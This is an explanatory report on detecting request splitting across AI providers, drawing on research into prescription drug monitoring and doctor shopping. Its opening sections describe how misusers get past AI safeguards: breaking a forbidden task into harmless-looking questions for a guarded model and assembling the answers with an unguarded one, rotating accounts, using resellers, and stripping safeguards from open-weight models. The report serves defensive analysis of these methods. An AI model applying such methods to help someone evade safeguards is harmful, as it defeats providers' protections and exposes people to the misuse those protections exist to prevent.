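# Detecting people who split requests across many providers: lessons from prescription monitoring for AI services

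## How splitting requests defeats a single gatekeeper

A patient who wants more of an opioid painkiller than any one doctor would prescribe can visit six doctors and tell none of them about the others. Similarly, a person who wants an AI model's help with a project that the company running the model would refuse can open accounts at several companies and bring one part of the project to each. Both are examples of request splitting, the practice of spreading requests over several gatekeepers, or over several accounts, so that no gatekeeper sees enough to act. A gatekeeper is any person or organization that can grant or refuse a request, such as a doctor, pharmacy, bank, online platform or AI company.

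In medicine, splitting requests is called doctor shopping, which means getting overlapping prescriptions from several prescribers who do not know of each other. McDonald and Carlson (2013), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Opioid Diversion by “Doctor Shoppers”*, attribute it to missing information. Without common health records, physicians often have to rely on what a new patient tells them, and a patient who uses different pharmacies and pays cash leaves little evidence. US states tried to provide the missing information through prescription drug monitoring programs (PDMPs), databases of dispensed controlled drugs that prescribers and pharmacists can search by patient.

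A PDMP is one kind of shared register, a record that several gatekeepers contribute to and that any of them can check or receive alerts from. Banks and online platforms have built others. AI companies have begun to share signals, meaning information about suspected abuse, such as an email address, a network address or a description of a method. Researchers have studied PDMPs for two decades, far longer than they have studied anything comparable in AI.

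### Twelve requests, six gatekeepers

Suppose six gatekeepers each investigate anyone who makes five requests to them in a month. A person who wants twelve can make two to each without being investigated. A shared register would count all twelve, and would reach five before the person was halfway through. In general, if each of n gatekeepers investigates at t requests, a person can make n(t − 1) requests without alerting any of them. Here that is 6 × 4 = 24, twelve more than this person wanted, and each additional gatekeeper would add another four. A gatekeeper working alone can only respond by lowering its own limit. To catch this person, it would have to lower the limit to two, and would then investigate everyone who makes a second request within a month.

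Adding up a person's prescriptions is mostly counting, because each one is for much the same thing. Requests to an AI model can be harder to add up. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who breaks a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions, asks a strong and well-guarded model to answer them, and has a weaker model without safeguards assemble the answers. Limiting the number of requests does not help much against this attack, since the questions may be few and resemble ordinary use. Only someone who sees several of the questions together can recognize the task.

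### How people reach AI models

An AI provider is a company that runs an AI model and lets others use it. The simpler way to use the model is to register an account, usually with an email address and sometimes a payment card, and type requests into a website or app. The other way is through a programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests directly, using a secret key tied to the customer's account. One key can carry requests from thousands of people who use the customer's product, and the provider may know nothing about anyone but the customer.

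Resellers, which sell on access to AI models, often through accounts opened under false identities, make it even harder for a provider to tell who is sending requests. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 that offer models from companies such as OpenAI and Google at lower prices or in countries where the companies do not sell. The resellers supply their own keys or credits, so the buyer never registers with the provider. Individuals who disclose no clear identity run 15 of the 17. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that resellers had spread traffic over large networks of fraudulent accounts and mixed different customers' requests together. Some buyers wanted the traffic for distillation, the training of one model on the answers of another, which is illicit when done covertly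 and without permission. The trade continues. In *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence*, Feldman (2026) describes a network of resellers that sells access to leading American models in China.

A person can also do without a provider by using an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run privately, so that nobody else sees the requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of research on AI risks, notes that the use of these models is harder to monitor, that their release can't be reversed, and that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of them. An earlier update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, adds that people have already adapted many open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to switch off their safeguards.

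This limits what any register among AI providers could achieve, because a register matters most for work that private models cannot yet do. A register could still help where private models are as good as the providers' models because, as Brown and colleagues point out, a provider may run the same model much faster than an attacker could at home, or connect it to tools and data that the attacker lacks.

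### What a shared register needs

A shared register can't catch anyone without a common identifier for each person, a common thing to record, a rule for when a pattern matters, and someone to act when it does.

The identifier is often the weak point, even in medicine, where patients have legal names and birth dates. The 2015 review *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* notes that these details must be correct when the patient reports them, when the prescriber writes them, when the pharmacy enters them, and when a clinician types them into a search. At the time, only 22 states required a patient to show identification before receiving a controlled drug. McDonald and Carlson used encrypted personal details to link 146.1 million opioid prescriptions from 2008 to individual patients, but they could not match people who used aliases.

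France comes closer to solving the problem. *Early Detection of Prescription Drug Abuse Using Doctor Shopping Monitoring* (Soeiro, Lacroix and colleagues, 2021) uses a national claims database that covers almost all of the country's 67 million inhabitants and gives each person a single pseudonym that stays the same over time and across the country. AI providers have no comparable shared database. Even within a single company, the defence that Brown and colleagues propose assumes that the provider can tie requests to a stable account. They acknowledge that an attacker might rotate accounts, though this would require new payment details and might look suspicious. If requests come through a reseller, one account may represent many unrelated people.

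Deciding what to record is easier in medicine, since a prescription already has a drug, a dose and a date, but there are still choices to make. Soeiro and colleagues count only the surplus from overlapping prescriptions. If a patient receives a quantity Q while n prescribers' periods of treatment overlap, they attribute Q − Q/n to doctor shopping. For a patient who gets 90 tablets from three overlapping prescribers, they would attribute 60 to doctor shopping, and the other 30 may be treatment the patient needs.

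There is no standard unit for AI. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes a list of components that dangerous projects require. A provider would tick off whatever a user has obtained over many separate conversations. *BinaryShield* (2025) instead converts a message that a service has already recognised as an attack into a fingerprint, which a second service can compare with its own fingerprints without reading the original message. This would reveal one attacker sending variants of the same message to two companies. It would do little against someone who sends each company a different innocent-looking fragment, because neither company would have recognised an attack.

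Monitoring programs use a rule to determine which records to flag. Virginia has used a threshold of 10 prescriptions from 10 providers within six months, according to the 2018 review *Optimal Implementation of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs in the Emergency Department*. The Australian state of Victoria has a far stricter rule. Its system raises an alert at four prescribers in 90 days, as Picco, Jung and colleagues (2026) explain in *Impact of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Implementation*. Small changes to a rule can greatly change the share of patients flagged. McDonald and Carlson cite an analysis of Massachusetts records from 2006, in which a threshold of at least three prescribers and three pharmacies in a year flagged 1.6 percent of the patients who received the most tightly controlled opioids. Raising both numbers to five reduced the share to 0.2 percent.

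A patient who fills a prescription on December 30 has one more prescriber for that year than a similar patient who fills it on January 2. McDonald and Carlson concluded that any fixed cut-off must therefore misclassify some people, and in their model there were many misclassifications.

Someone then has to respond to the alert. In Victoria, it appears in the software the doctor or pharmacist is already using. Virginia's automatic reports go to an authority that can investigate them. By contrast, McDonald and Carlson found that in the early 2010s most American physicians did not look at the databases their states had built for them. An AI company that receives an alert might close an account, watch it more closely or do nothing, and a register needs some understanding of which response to expect.

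### Honest people with many gatekeepers

Registers record what people do but usually not why, and definitions of doctor shopping reflect this. According to *The majority of opioid prescriptions in Israel between 2010 and 2020* (2025), most count prescribers and pharmacies over 90 days to two years. Many people have high counts for innocent reasons. Soeiro and colleagues mention cancer and palliative care, referrals from a general practitioner to a specialist, long waiting times, and lost confidence in a diagnosis. *Doctor shopping among chronic noncancer pain patients treated with opioids* (2021), a study from Quebec, adds convenience, price, and the unavailability of a prescriber or a drug.

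*Polypharmacy, pain-related disability, and treatment fragmentation among U.S. adults* (2026) examined adults whose pain limited them moderately or severely and whom no clinician had advised to cut down on alcohol or tobacco. More than a quarter saw five or more kinds of specialist, including eye doctors and cardiologists, so the figure measures how scattered care can be, not how many people hold several opioid prescriptions. The Victorian data are more relevant to the alert. Picco and colleagues found that 96 percent of episodes with four or more prescribers took place within a single clinic, where a patient may see whichever doctor is free. Their records left out many specialists and some clinics, so the true share may be lower, but most of the episodes the rule picked up there do not appear to involve doctors who were unaware of each other. Picco and colleagues also note that little is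 known about whether clinicians who receive an alert can tell misuse from complex medical needs.

People also use several AI providers for ordinary reasons. A programmer may pay two companies because one model writes better code and the other is cheaper, and keep a third account for work. Even buying from a reseller is weak evidence of bad intent. Zhang and colleagues linked the 17 services they found to 187 academic papers, many of them by researchers in places where the official services are unavailable. They do not treat such use as misconduct in itself.

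### Why most flags can be wrong

The share of flagged people who really did what the register looks for is the positive predictive value. It depends on three quantities. The base rate p is the share of everyone screened who is splitting requests. The detection rate s is the share of those people whom the test catches. The false-positive rate f is the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake; each such person is a false positive. Correct flags then make up ps of the population and mistaken ones (1 − p)f, so that

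positive predictive value = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If 1,000 people in a population of one million split requests, a test that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else will correctly flag 900 people and wrongly flag 9,990 of the other 999,000. About 8 percent of the 10,890 people flagged will have split requests.

Even if the test caught all 1,000, the share of flags that are correct would rise only to about 9 percent. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise it to 47 percent, and screening a group in which splitting is ten times as common would raise it about as much. The results therefore depend heavily on who is in the register. McDonald and Carlson estimated that at most about 0.7 percent of American opioid patients in 2008 belonged to an extreme group whom they presumed to be doctor shoppers. At that base rate, about 39 percent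 of the same imaginary test's flags would be correct. Nobody has a comparable estimate for the customers of AI companies, and a person can make splitting harder to detect by hiding a few telling requests among many harmless ones.

Real patients show the same uncertainty. McDonald and Carlson estimated that a woman born in 1972 who never paid cash and saw exactly seven prescribers in ten months had a 0.47 probability of belonging to the extreme group. An expert panel had accepted six prescribers a year as a reason to look more closely, yet slightly more than half of these women, with seven, probably belonged to the ordinary groups. Even members of the extreme group are only presumed to be doctor shopping, since prescription records do not contain motives. Soeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure a method's predictive value without an agreed way of establishing who is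 doctor shopping, so they tested theirs by checking whether it picked out the drugs and doses already known for abuse.

A low predictive value may be acceptable if a flag leads a doctor to ask one more question, but it is much harder to defend if the patient loses treatment or the user loses an account. The cases ahead therefore raise four separate questions: how much request splitting a register detects, whether harm falls as a result, how many people it wrongly flags and how that affects them, and how much privacy everyone in it gives up. A register can do well on one and badly on another. It may detect splitting without reducing harm if the people turned away find a street dealer or an open-weight model, and the surest way to reduce wrong flags is often to collect more information about everybody.

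## Prescription monitoring in US states and its effect on doctor shopping

American states collected records of prescriptions long before doctors could use them. New York began in the early 1900s, and other states followed with multi-part paper forms. McDonald and Carlson note that these forms may have helped investigators but did not inform physicians. Several states moved their records onto computers in the 1990s, and federal money helped prescription drug monitoring programs (PDMPs) spread from 2002. By 2017, every state had a working PDMP or had passed a law to create one (Puac-Polanco, Chihuri and colleagues, 2020, *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs and Prescription Opioid–Related Outcomes in the United States*).

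### One prescription's path through the system

When a doctor prescribes a patient 30 oxycodone tablets, the state's database has no record of it until a pharmacy dispenses the tablets and reports the drug, quantity, date, prescriber and patient. The database therefore omits prescriptions that patients never fill and visits to doctors who refuse to write one.

The pharmacy then uploads the record, by a deadline that varies by state. Florida's program gave pharmacies seven days in the early 2010s. Oklahoma pioneered real-time updates, while Kentucky considered them but settled for daily ones, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' 2016 report, also titled *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs*. Under a seven-day rule, a patient could fill prescriptions from four doctors between Monday and Friday, and each doctor who searched might find an empty record. A new program has this problem for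 longer because it starts with no history.

Next, the database must link the records that belong to the same person, despite errors and variations in how details are entered. If one pharmacy enters "Katherine Jones" and another enters "Kathy Jones" at an old address, a strict matching rule will split one patient into two, and each half may look harmless. A loose rule may merge a father and son who share a name and address, and show a doctor the father's prescriptions under the son's name. The company that supplied McDonald and Carlson's data used probabilistic matching, which weighs several details together (names, birth date, sex, address and insurance number) and can therefore tolerate a mistake in one of them.

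When the patient visits a second doctor, that doctor can log in, enter the patient's details and read a list of earlier prescriptions. Some states let an assistant do this. The list generally covers only prescriptions written and filled in that state (Buchmueller and Carey, 2017, *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*). Some programs also send unsolicited reports, which warn prescribers or pharmacies about a patient before anyone has searched. Other states banned such reports, at least in the early 2010s.

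The doctor still has to interpret the list, and may be reassured by one earlier prescriber but refuse to prescribe if there are six. *Prescription drug monitoring programs evaluation* (Tay, Makeham and colleagues, 2023) cites a review that found clinicians also used the information to counsel patients, contact other prescribers, refer people for treatment or choose another drug, and that some treated the patient with suspicion.

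### How common doctor shopping was

McDonald and Carlson's estimate for 2008 covers the whole country and predates nearly all the must-check laws, which require prescribers to search the PDMP before prescribing certain drugs. They started with 19 million people who bought opioids in the first two months of the year and counted how many different prescribers each person used over the next ten months. They found that 359,000 people had more than five prescribers, whereas about 19,000 would have if all the patients had belonged to one population, with differences only for age, sex and method of payment.

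A mixture of three populations fitted the counts much better. Most patients were in a group that averaged less than one prescriber over the ten months. A second group averaged between one and four, depending on age and how they paid. The third, an extreme group of presumed doctor shoppers, averaged about ten. Patients in this group who paid cash at least once averaged 15, compared with 8 for those who always used insurance.

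The extreme group contained about 135,000 people, or 0.7 percent of the patients. They averaged 32 opioid prescriptions each. Together they received 1.9 percent of all opioid prescriptions in the country and 4 percent of the opioids by weight, enough to give each of them the equivalent of 109 milligrams of morphine a day for a year. A few patients saw more than 200 prescribers. People in their mid to late twenties were ten times as likely to be in the group as people twice their age.

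Other definitions give very different figures. One analysis of California's 2007 records counted anyone who got the same drug from two prescribers and two pharmacies within 30 days, and attributed 12.8 percent of the state's opioid prescriptions to doctor shopping. McDonald and Carlson object that this would include many legitimate purchases, such as a refill from another physician in the same practice. A national study that required overlapping prescriptions and at least three pharmacies classified 0.3 percent of patients as doctor shoppers.

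Based on McDonald and Carlson's figures, a PDMP that stopped every doctor shopper in 2008 would have reduced the weight of opioids dispensed at pharmacies by only about 4 percent. If prescribing falls by much more than that after a state strengthens its program, other patients must be getting fewer opioids too.

### Laws that oblige doctors to check

When checking was voluntary, only about 20 percent of health professionals on average had enrolled in or were using the system, according to *Mandatory Enrollment And Use of PDMPs* (2020), a briefing from the federally funded PDMP Training and Technical Assistance Center, which supports the programs. A year after Florida's program opened, fewer than one in ten physicians had created a login.

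The first must-check laws were narrow. Nevada's, from 2007, applied only when a prescriber had reason to believe the patient wanted the drug for something other than treatment. Such a law does little about a patient who tells a convincing story. Oklahoma's, from 2010, covered only methadone. In 2012 and 2013, Kentucky, West Virginia, New Mexico, Tennessee and New York required a check whether or not the prescriber was suspicious. By 2020, 46 states had some kind of must-check law. Many require a check for a patient's first opioid prescription and at intervals afterward. Minnesota, for example, requires a search for each new patient and at least one every three months for continuing patients, according to the State of Minnesota's *Encouraging Prescription Monitoring Program (PMP) Engagement*.

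Searches rose greatly in the states that acted early, and recorded doctor shopping fell. The figures below are from the PDMP Training and Technical Assistance Center. The monthly averages are rounded, and each state used its own definition of doctor shopping.

| State | Searches per month, before and after | People over the state's doctor-shopping threshold | Prescribing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 11,000 to about 1.3 million | Down 75% from late 2012 to late 2013 | Opioid prescriptions down 9.5% |
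| Kentucky | 68,000 (2011) to 382,000 (2013) | No figure | Doses of all controlled drugs down 8.5% |
| Tennessee | 124,000 (2011) to 537,000 (2015) | Down 50% from 2011 to 2015 | Opioid prescriptions down 8% from 2012 to 2015 |
| Ohio | 76,000 (2010) to 608,000 (2013) | Down nearly 60% from 2010 to 2013 | Hydrocodone prescriptions down 11% and oxycodone down 9% from 2012 to 2013 |

The rise in searches is almost certainly due to the laws, since nothing else would explain a hundredfold increase in New York. The falls in doctor shopping are weaker evidence that the laws worked. Each compares a state only with its own past, so it includes the effects of anything else that changed, such as new prescribing guidelines, news coverage of the opioid crisis or police action against clinics. Kentucky and Ohio also introduced rules for pain clinics at about the same time as their must-check laws, and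 Kentucky, Ohio and New York began to require more frequent uploads.

*Impact of a prescription drug monitoring program use mandate* (2019), a study of New York City, treats September 2012 to July 2013 as a separate period because the law had passed but was not yet in force. The state's 75 percent fall is measured from a quarter within that period, when some prescribers may already have been changing their habits.

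The changes in prescribing also do not seem to come from doctor shoppers alone. In New York, hydrocodone prescriptions fell by 20 percent while oxycodone prescriptions rose slightly, even though McDonald and Carlson had found that oxycodone had the largest share of prescriptions going to the extreme group. Total prescribing fell by 8 or 9 percent in several states, more than four times the share of prescriptions that this group had received nationally in 2008. Doctors must have been prescribing less to other patients as well, or something besides the laws affected prescribing.

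Must-check laws might reduce prescribing even if the records contained no useful information. In a study of Kentucky, Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson (2022) point out that such a law adds a "hassle cost", because physicians have to log in and search before writing an opioid prescription. Some may prescribe something else to avoid the trouble. That would reduce opioid use among people who need pain relief as well as people who misuse the drugs, and a simple count of prescriptions wouldn't show how much of the drop came from each group.

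### Comparing states with and without the laws

Buchmueller and Carey made the missing comparison between states that adopted must-check laws and states that did not. They used a random 5 percent sample of patients in Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people, from 2007 to 2013, which included about 950,000 people in each half-year. Seventeen states started voluntary programs in that period, and ten adopted some form of must-check law.

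Their method, known as difference-in-differences, subtracts the change that happened elsewhere. Suppose the number of patients with five or more prescribers falls from 25 to 20 per 1,000 in a state with a new law, and from 24 to 21 in states without one. The law gets credit for two of the five. In the full model,

Yₛₜ = δₛ + δₜ + β × lawₛₜ + εₛₜ

Y is the outcome in state s and half-year t, and β is the effect of the law. The first δ accounts for lasting differences between states, the second δ accounts for changes common to all states, and ε is the unexplained remainder.

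Voluntary programs had no detectable benefit, even when Buchmueller and Carey allowed them six months to build up records. Must-check laws reduced the share of opioid users with five or more prescribers in a half-year by 8 percent, the share using five or more pharmacies by 16 percent, and the share with overlapping prescriptions for the same drug by 6 percent. These reductions are much smaller than those the states had reported. On average, 23 of every 1,000 opioid users had five or more prescribers, so an 8 percent reduction means about two fewer people per 1,000.

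Several checks support the view that the laws caused these changes. The laws had no effect on prescriptions for statins or antidepressants, which patients have little reason to collect from several doctors. Leaving out any one state barely changed the results. Buchmueller and Carey also looked at states that had passed the accompanying measures without a must-check law. Ten let assistants search and 20 required more frequent uploads, and neither measure had a significant effect by itself.

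More than two-thirds of the effect on several measures came from disabled people with low incomes. They had the highest rates of apparent misuse, so the laws may have reached the right patients. Buchmueller and Carey acknowledge that doctors may instead have been quicker to suspect these patients and checked their prescription records more often where the law left that to the doctor's judgment. Cancer patients did not lose access to large quantities of opioids, which suggests that doctors could recognize at least one group with an obvious need.

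The benefits of extending such laws may have diminished over time. *Prescription drug monitoring programs and perioperative opioid prescribing and adverse events* (2025) compares 21 states that introduced must-check laws in 2017 and 2018 with states that had none. Across 597,455 operations on Medicare patients aged 65 or over, it finds no change in opioid prescribing after surgery, high-risk prescribing or harm to patients. The study does not test doctor shopping directly, and surgeons may learn little from the database because patients recovering from an operation have an evident reason for pain relief. But most must-check laws cover these prescriptions too, and the study found no measurable benefit from the extra searches.

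### Australia's real-time system

Alerts in doctors' software in Victoria, Australia, warn of multiple prescribers, high doses and dangerous drug combinations, and one click opens the patient's record. Use of the monitoring system was voluntary from April 2019 and compulsory from April 2020, so Picco and colleagues could examine the two stages separately.

Researchers analyzed records from 562 general practices between 2017 and 2023. For comparison, they used medicines that the monitoring system did not cover at the time, such as antidepressants, which many of the same patients take. When the voluntary system began, the number of people with four or more prescribers of monitored medicines fell immediately by 3.55 per 1,000, relative to the other medicines. This was 15.4 percent below the rate the researchers expected without the system, and the trend continued to improve over the following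 year.

Making the system compulsory produced no further immediate fall, and the trend then worsened. This appears to contradict the American evidence that voluntary programs do nothing, but American doctors in those programs had to remember to search, whereas Victorian doctors saw alerts automatically. Picco and colleagues suggest that the voluntary year gave clinicians time to take up the system, which would have left less room for improvement once it became compulsory. Compulsory use also began as COVID-19 was disrupting medical care, so its effect is hard to isolate.

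It is less clear that the system reduced doctor shopping in the usual sense, since nearly every episode took place within a single clinic. Patients aged 85 or over also had higher odds than those aged 20 to 44 of having several prescribers before the system began but not after. McDonald and Carlson's extreme group, by contrast, was concentrated among people in their twenties and thirties. Some of the Victorian improvement may therefore have come from doctors in the same practice coordinating the care of elderly patients, which is a different benefit from catching people who deceive their doctors.

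### Trials of letters and alerts

Because states choose when to pass their laws, comparisons between states cannot rule out every other explanation for the results. Randomized trials could do so, but the available ones test ways of getting doctors to use the monitoring data, not the effects of the laws.

Minnesota ran the first of two large trials in 2021, randomly assigning 12,000 prescribers to receive one of three letters or none. Each had at least one patient with overlapping prescriptions for an opioid and a second type of drug that makes opioids more dangerous, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*. One letter described the new must-check law, and another gave guidance on risky combinations. The letter about the law did more to increase use of the database, but neither changed prescribing, according to the same team's report on the second trial, *Prescription Drug Monitoring Program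 Reminder Emails, Program Use, and Prescribing* (Sacarny, Avilova and colleagues, 2025).

The second trial tested emails to clinicians who were not following the law. In 2023, two years after Minnesota made searching compulsory, 32 percent of the state's opioid prescriptions came from clinicians who did not search the database. Sacarny and colleagues divided 7,872 such clinicians into three equal groups. The first received emails about their legal duty, the second received emails about the clinical benefits of checking, and the third received no emails.

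Within 60 days, 38.3 percent of the clinicians who received the legal message had done what it asked, such as opening an account or starting to search the database. The figure was 25.9 percent for the clinical message and 11.8 percent for the group without emails. The effect on database use lasted at least seven months. But the average of five measures of risky opioid prescribing, including days on which a patient had overlapping opioids from more than one prescriber, hardly differed between the groups. Across 14 separate measures, the results ruled out reductions of more than about 6 percent on average.

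This result leaves open whether searching is useful, because the legal emails led to only 0.58 additional searches per clinician over the 60 days. Only 0.17 per clinician, or about 450 across all 2,624 clinicians, were for patients with a history of risky opioid prescriptions. Sacarny and colleagues add that these late adopters prescribed few risky opioids to begin with and may respond less to what they find than doctors who started searching years earlier.

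*Responsible Prescribing of Opioids for Chronic Non-Cancer Pain*, a review of the research on opioid prescribing, describes a smaller trial with a more encouraging result. The trial included 754 patients who had used at least three prescribers and three pharmacies within three months. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers sent each patient's prescription history to all of that patient's prescribers, with a letter on how to reduce the risk. Over the following year, these patients' number of prescribers fell by 24 percent more than in the comparison group, and their number of opioid prescriptions fell by 15 percent more.

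The important difference is probably what the doctors received. A reminder prompts a doctor to look up patients, most of whom will turn out to be ordinary. In the smaller trial, doctors received the record of a particular patient after someone else had found a reason for concern. The records came from insurance claims, and the trial did not measure overdoses or other harm, so it shows only that a targeted alert can change how many doctors a patient sees.

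Unsolicited reports have not always had visible effects on a larger scale. Puac-Polanco and colleagues describe a study covering 1999 to 2005, in which states that sent such reports dispensed almost exactly as much opioid per person as states with prescription drug monitoring programs in general. But some of those reports went to the police rather than to doctors, and doctor shopping accounts for a few percent of total dispensing, so the total is a poor measure of it.

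The wording of a message can also affect prescribing. *A randomized trial looking at planning prompts to reduce opioid prescribing* (Doctor, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) tested personalized letters to 541 clinicians in Los Angeles County. Half of the letters included prompts to plan what to do when a particular situation arose. Clinicians who received the prompts reduced the quantity of opioids they prescribed by about 13 percent relative to those who received the standard letter. The trial did not test access to a PDMP, but the result suggests that doctors may need a plan for acting on information as well as the information itself.

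### Why reviews of the evidence disagree

*Effectiveness of Prescription Monitoring Programs in Reducing Opioid Prescribing* (Wilson, Hayden and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 24 studies that compared places or periods with and without monitoring. It found no good evidence that the programs reduced opioid prescribing overall, and mixed results on the use of multiple providers. A year later, Puac-Polanco and colleagues reviewed 29 American studies and reached a more favorable conclusion, because 11 of the 16 studies that examined prescribing found a reduction. They criticized the earlier review for using too few search terms and not considering how programs differ.

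Counting favorable studies gives equal weight to very unequal evidence. The 11 include a study of about 6,200 visits to one dental clinic in New York and another of 2.6 million patients in Florida and Georgia. Tay and colleagues examined 12 reviews. Of the seven that looked at outcomes, five found limited or mixed evidence. Tay and colleagues rated eight of the 12 as low or critically low in quality, and found no study of whether the programs were worth their cost.

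Much of the disagreement comes from treating all PDMPs alike. Many early studies covered years when few doctors searched the databases, so they largely measured the effect of little-used systems. Puac-Polanco and colleagues found more consistent reductions where checking was mandatory, which matches the Medicare results.

More frequent updates should help too, but the evidence is weaker. Buchmueller and Carey cite one study that found better results in states that monitored more drugs and updated their records at least weekly, although it measured overdose deaths rather than doctor shopping. In their own analysis, faster uploads made no difference without a must-check law, because up-to-date records help only doctors who look at them.

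Researchers also measure different things. MDedge's *Monitoring Programs Cut Down on Doctor Shopping* reports that a federal study using national surveys concluded that compulsory programs reduced the odds of a patient getting pain relievers from multiple doctors by 80 percent. Buchmueller and Carey's 8 percent figure comes from insurance claims and uses a threshold of five prescribers. People may forget or conceal things in a survey, while insurance claims miss drugs bought with cash. A change in odds also differs from a change in the share of patients. Claims show more reliably what pharmacies dispensed, but neither figure applies to everyone.

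Finally, some states adopted several measures at once. Florida opened its PDMP at around the time it passed laws against "pill mills", clinics that hand out opioid prescriptions with little medical justification. The study of Florida and Georgia found that the volume of opioids prescribed in Florida fell by 2.5 kilograms a month after these changes. It attributes the fall to the database and the clinic laws together, but the laws may well account for most of it, since Florida did not even require doctors to register with the database.

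### Fewer recorded doctor shoppers and less misuse

Many studies stop counting a patient as a doctor shopper when the patient goes from five prescribers to four, even if the amount of opioids stays the same. To guard against this, Buchmueller and Carey tried other thresholds. The laws appeared to reduce doctor shopping at each one, although the estimates were less certain at the extremes.

Medicare billing records can also reveal failed attempts to get opioids, because a doctor who turns a patient away writes no prescription but still bills for seeing a new patient. If the laws had only made doctor shopping less successful, these visits might have risen as people tried more doctors. Instead, the share of opioid users with four or more new-patient visits in a half-year fell by 14 percent, and by 37 percent among people who had previously met the definition of doctor shopping. This is good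 evidence that some of them stopped going from doctor to doctor.

The evidence that patients took fewer drugs is much weaker. The share of opioid users receiving very high daily doses did not change, and there was no statistically significant fall in opioid poisonings. One reason may be that people can obtain large quantities without splitting requests. A third of the patients who received more than seven months' supply in six months had only one prescriber.

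Even patients who use many doctors may depend mainly on one. *The majority of opioid prescriptions in Israel between 2010 and 2020* cites an analysis of California's records in which doctor shoppers obtained 40 percent of their opioids, measured by strength, from their main prescriber. Only 9 percent came from doctors who prescribed to them once. If a must-check law mostly leads unfamiliar doctors to refuse, it could sharply reduce the number of prescribers these patients use while barely reducing the amount of opioids they obtain.

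Drugs can also reach someone through another person's prescription. *Assessment of Prescriber and Pharmacy Shopping Among the Family Members* examined 554,417 privately insured American patients who filled opioid prescriptions in 2016. For 0.6 percent of them, a family member met the criteria for doctor shopping. Usually the patient did not, so a doctor who searched for the patient would have seen nothing unusual. Buchmueller and Carey offer a similar explanation for the lack of a clear fall in poisonings. Their data record filled prescriptions, and people who lost one source of opioids may have found another.

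## How drug buyers adapted to monitoring

A fall in doctor shopping is worthwhile mainly if fewer people become addicted or die. While states were setting up their PDMPs, deaths from prescription opioids rose from 1.0 per 100,000 Americans in 1999 to 4.4 in 2016 (Fink, Schleimer and colleagues, 2018, *Association Between Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs and Nonfatal and Fatal Drug Overdoses*). Heroin deaths rose even faster, from 1.0 to 4.9 per 100,000 between 2010 and 2016. Researchers have studied whether the programs prevented some prescription opioid deaths and whether they drove some people to heroin.

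### Overdose deaths

Fink and colleagues searched 2,661 records and found 17 studies of PDMPs and overdoses. Of the ten that examined whether fatal overdoses changed after a program began, three found a fall, six found no change and one found a rise. Fink and colleagues rated this as low-strength evidence of a reduction, which seems generous. The six studies that used data from all 50 states found no change, while the three that found a fall covered only some states. One of those three looked at oxycodone deaths in Florida, and the other two left out states that had started their programs before 2003.

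The study that found a rise is also weak. It did not adequately adjust for existing differences between states with and without PDMPs, so it may only show that states with worse drug problems were more likely to start a program.

There is less evidence on nonfatal overdoses. Two studies of 11 metropolitan areas found no change, but a national study covering 2004 to 2014 found 31 percent fewer hospital and emergency visits related to prescription opioids.

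*The effectiveness of prescription drug monitoring programs at reducing opioid-related harms* (Rhodes, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 22 studies of a wider range of harms, including addiction, treatment admissions and crime. Thirteen dealt with overdoses and similar events. The review highlights only two significant results on deaths, one an increase and the other a decrease. None of the studies accounted for how often doctors used the databases.

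*State prescription drug monitoring programs and fatal drug overdoses* found that states whose programs had operated for at least five years had significantly higher death rates from both legal narcotics and illicit drugs. If the programs had only moved people from pills to heroin, deaths from legal narcotics should have fallen. The higher rates may instead reflect drug problems that were growing in those states regardless of the programs.

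### From pills to heroin

A program might prevent some deaths from prescription opioids while other people die after switching to heroin, so a count of all overdose deaths can hide both effects. Balestra, Liebert and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral Responses to Supply-Side Drug Policy During the Opioid Epidemic*, tried to separate them. They compared states before and after they introduced electronic PDMPs between 1993 and 2018, using insurance claims, drug shipments, surveys, street prices, hospital records and death certificates.

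The number of people with private Blue Cross Blue Shield insurance who received opioid prescriptions fell by about 13 percent. Buchmueller and Carey had found no such benefit from voluntary programs in Medicare. Balestra and colleagues suggest younger, privately insured patients may be more affected, but their study also includes programs in states with must-check laws, which may explain part of the difference.

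Doctors wrote fewer opioid prescriptions but did not reduce the dose or length of the ones they wrote. The number of patients starting opioids fell by about 22 percent, which could prevent some future addictions. But the number of people receiving more than 90 days' supply in a year also fell, by 12 percent. Because doses did not shrink for patients who still had prescriptions, Balestra and colleagues infer that doctors were cutting some long-term patients off instead of gradually lowering their doses. A dependent patient who suddenly loses access to opioids may go through withdrawal and has a strong reason to look for them elsewhere.

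Prices suggest that diverted pills became scarcer. After a program began, the street price of oxycodone rose about 15 percent and that of morphine about 18 percent, while prices for Viagra-type drugs and Ritalin, which PDMPs should not affect, did not change. In a national survey, the number of people who had ever used heroin rose 8.5 percent, although this estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The number of people receiving treatment for drug use did not increase.

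From these figures, Balestra and colleagues estimate that about one person started using heroin for every six who lost access to prescription opioids. They divide the proportional rise in heroin users by the proportional fall in prescription recipients, then adjust for the different sizes of the two groups. The estimate ranges from about one in 17 to one in four, depending on what they assume about publicly insured patients. The survey did not follow individuals, so the new heroin users may not be the same people who lost access. Some may never have had a prescription and may have bought pills from someone who did.

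Even if only one person in six switches to heroin, the extra deaths could cancel out the benefit to the other five. Suppose 600 people lose their prescriptions, 500 of them stop taking opioids, and 100 start using heroin. If heroin is six times as likely to kill a user as the pills were, the number of deaths will stay the same. If it is more dangerous than that, deaths will rise.

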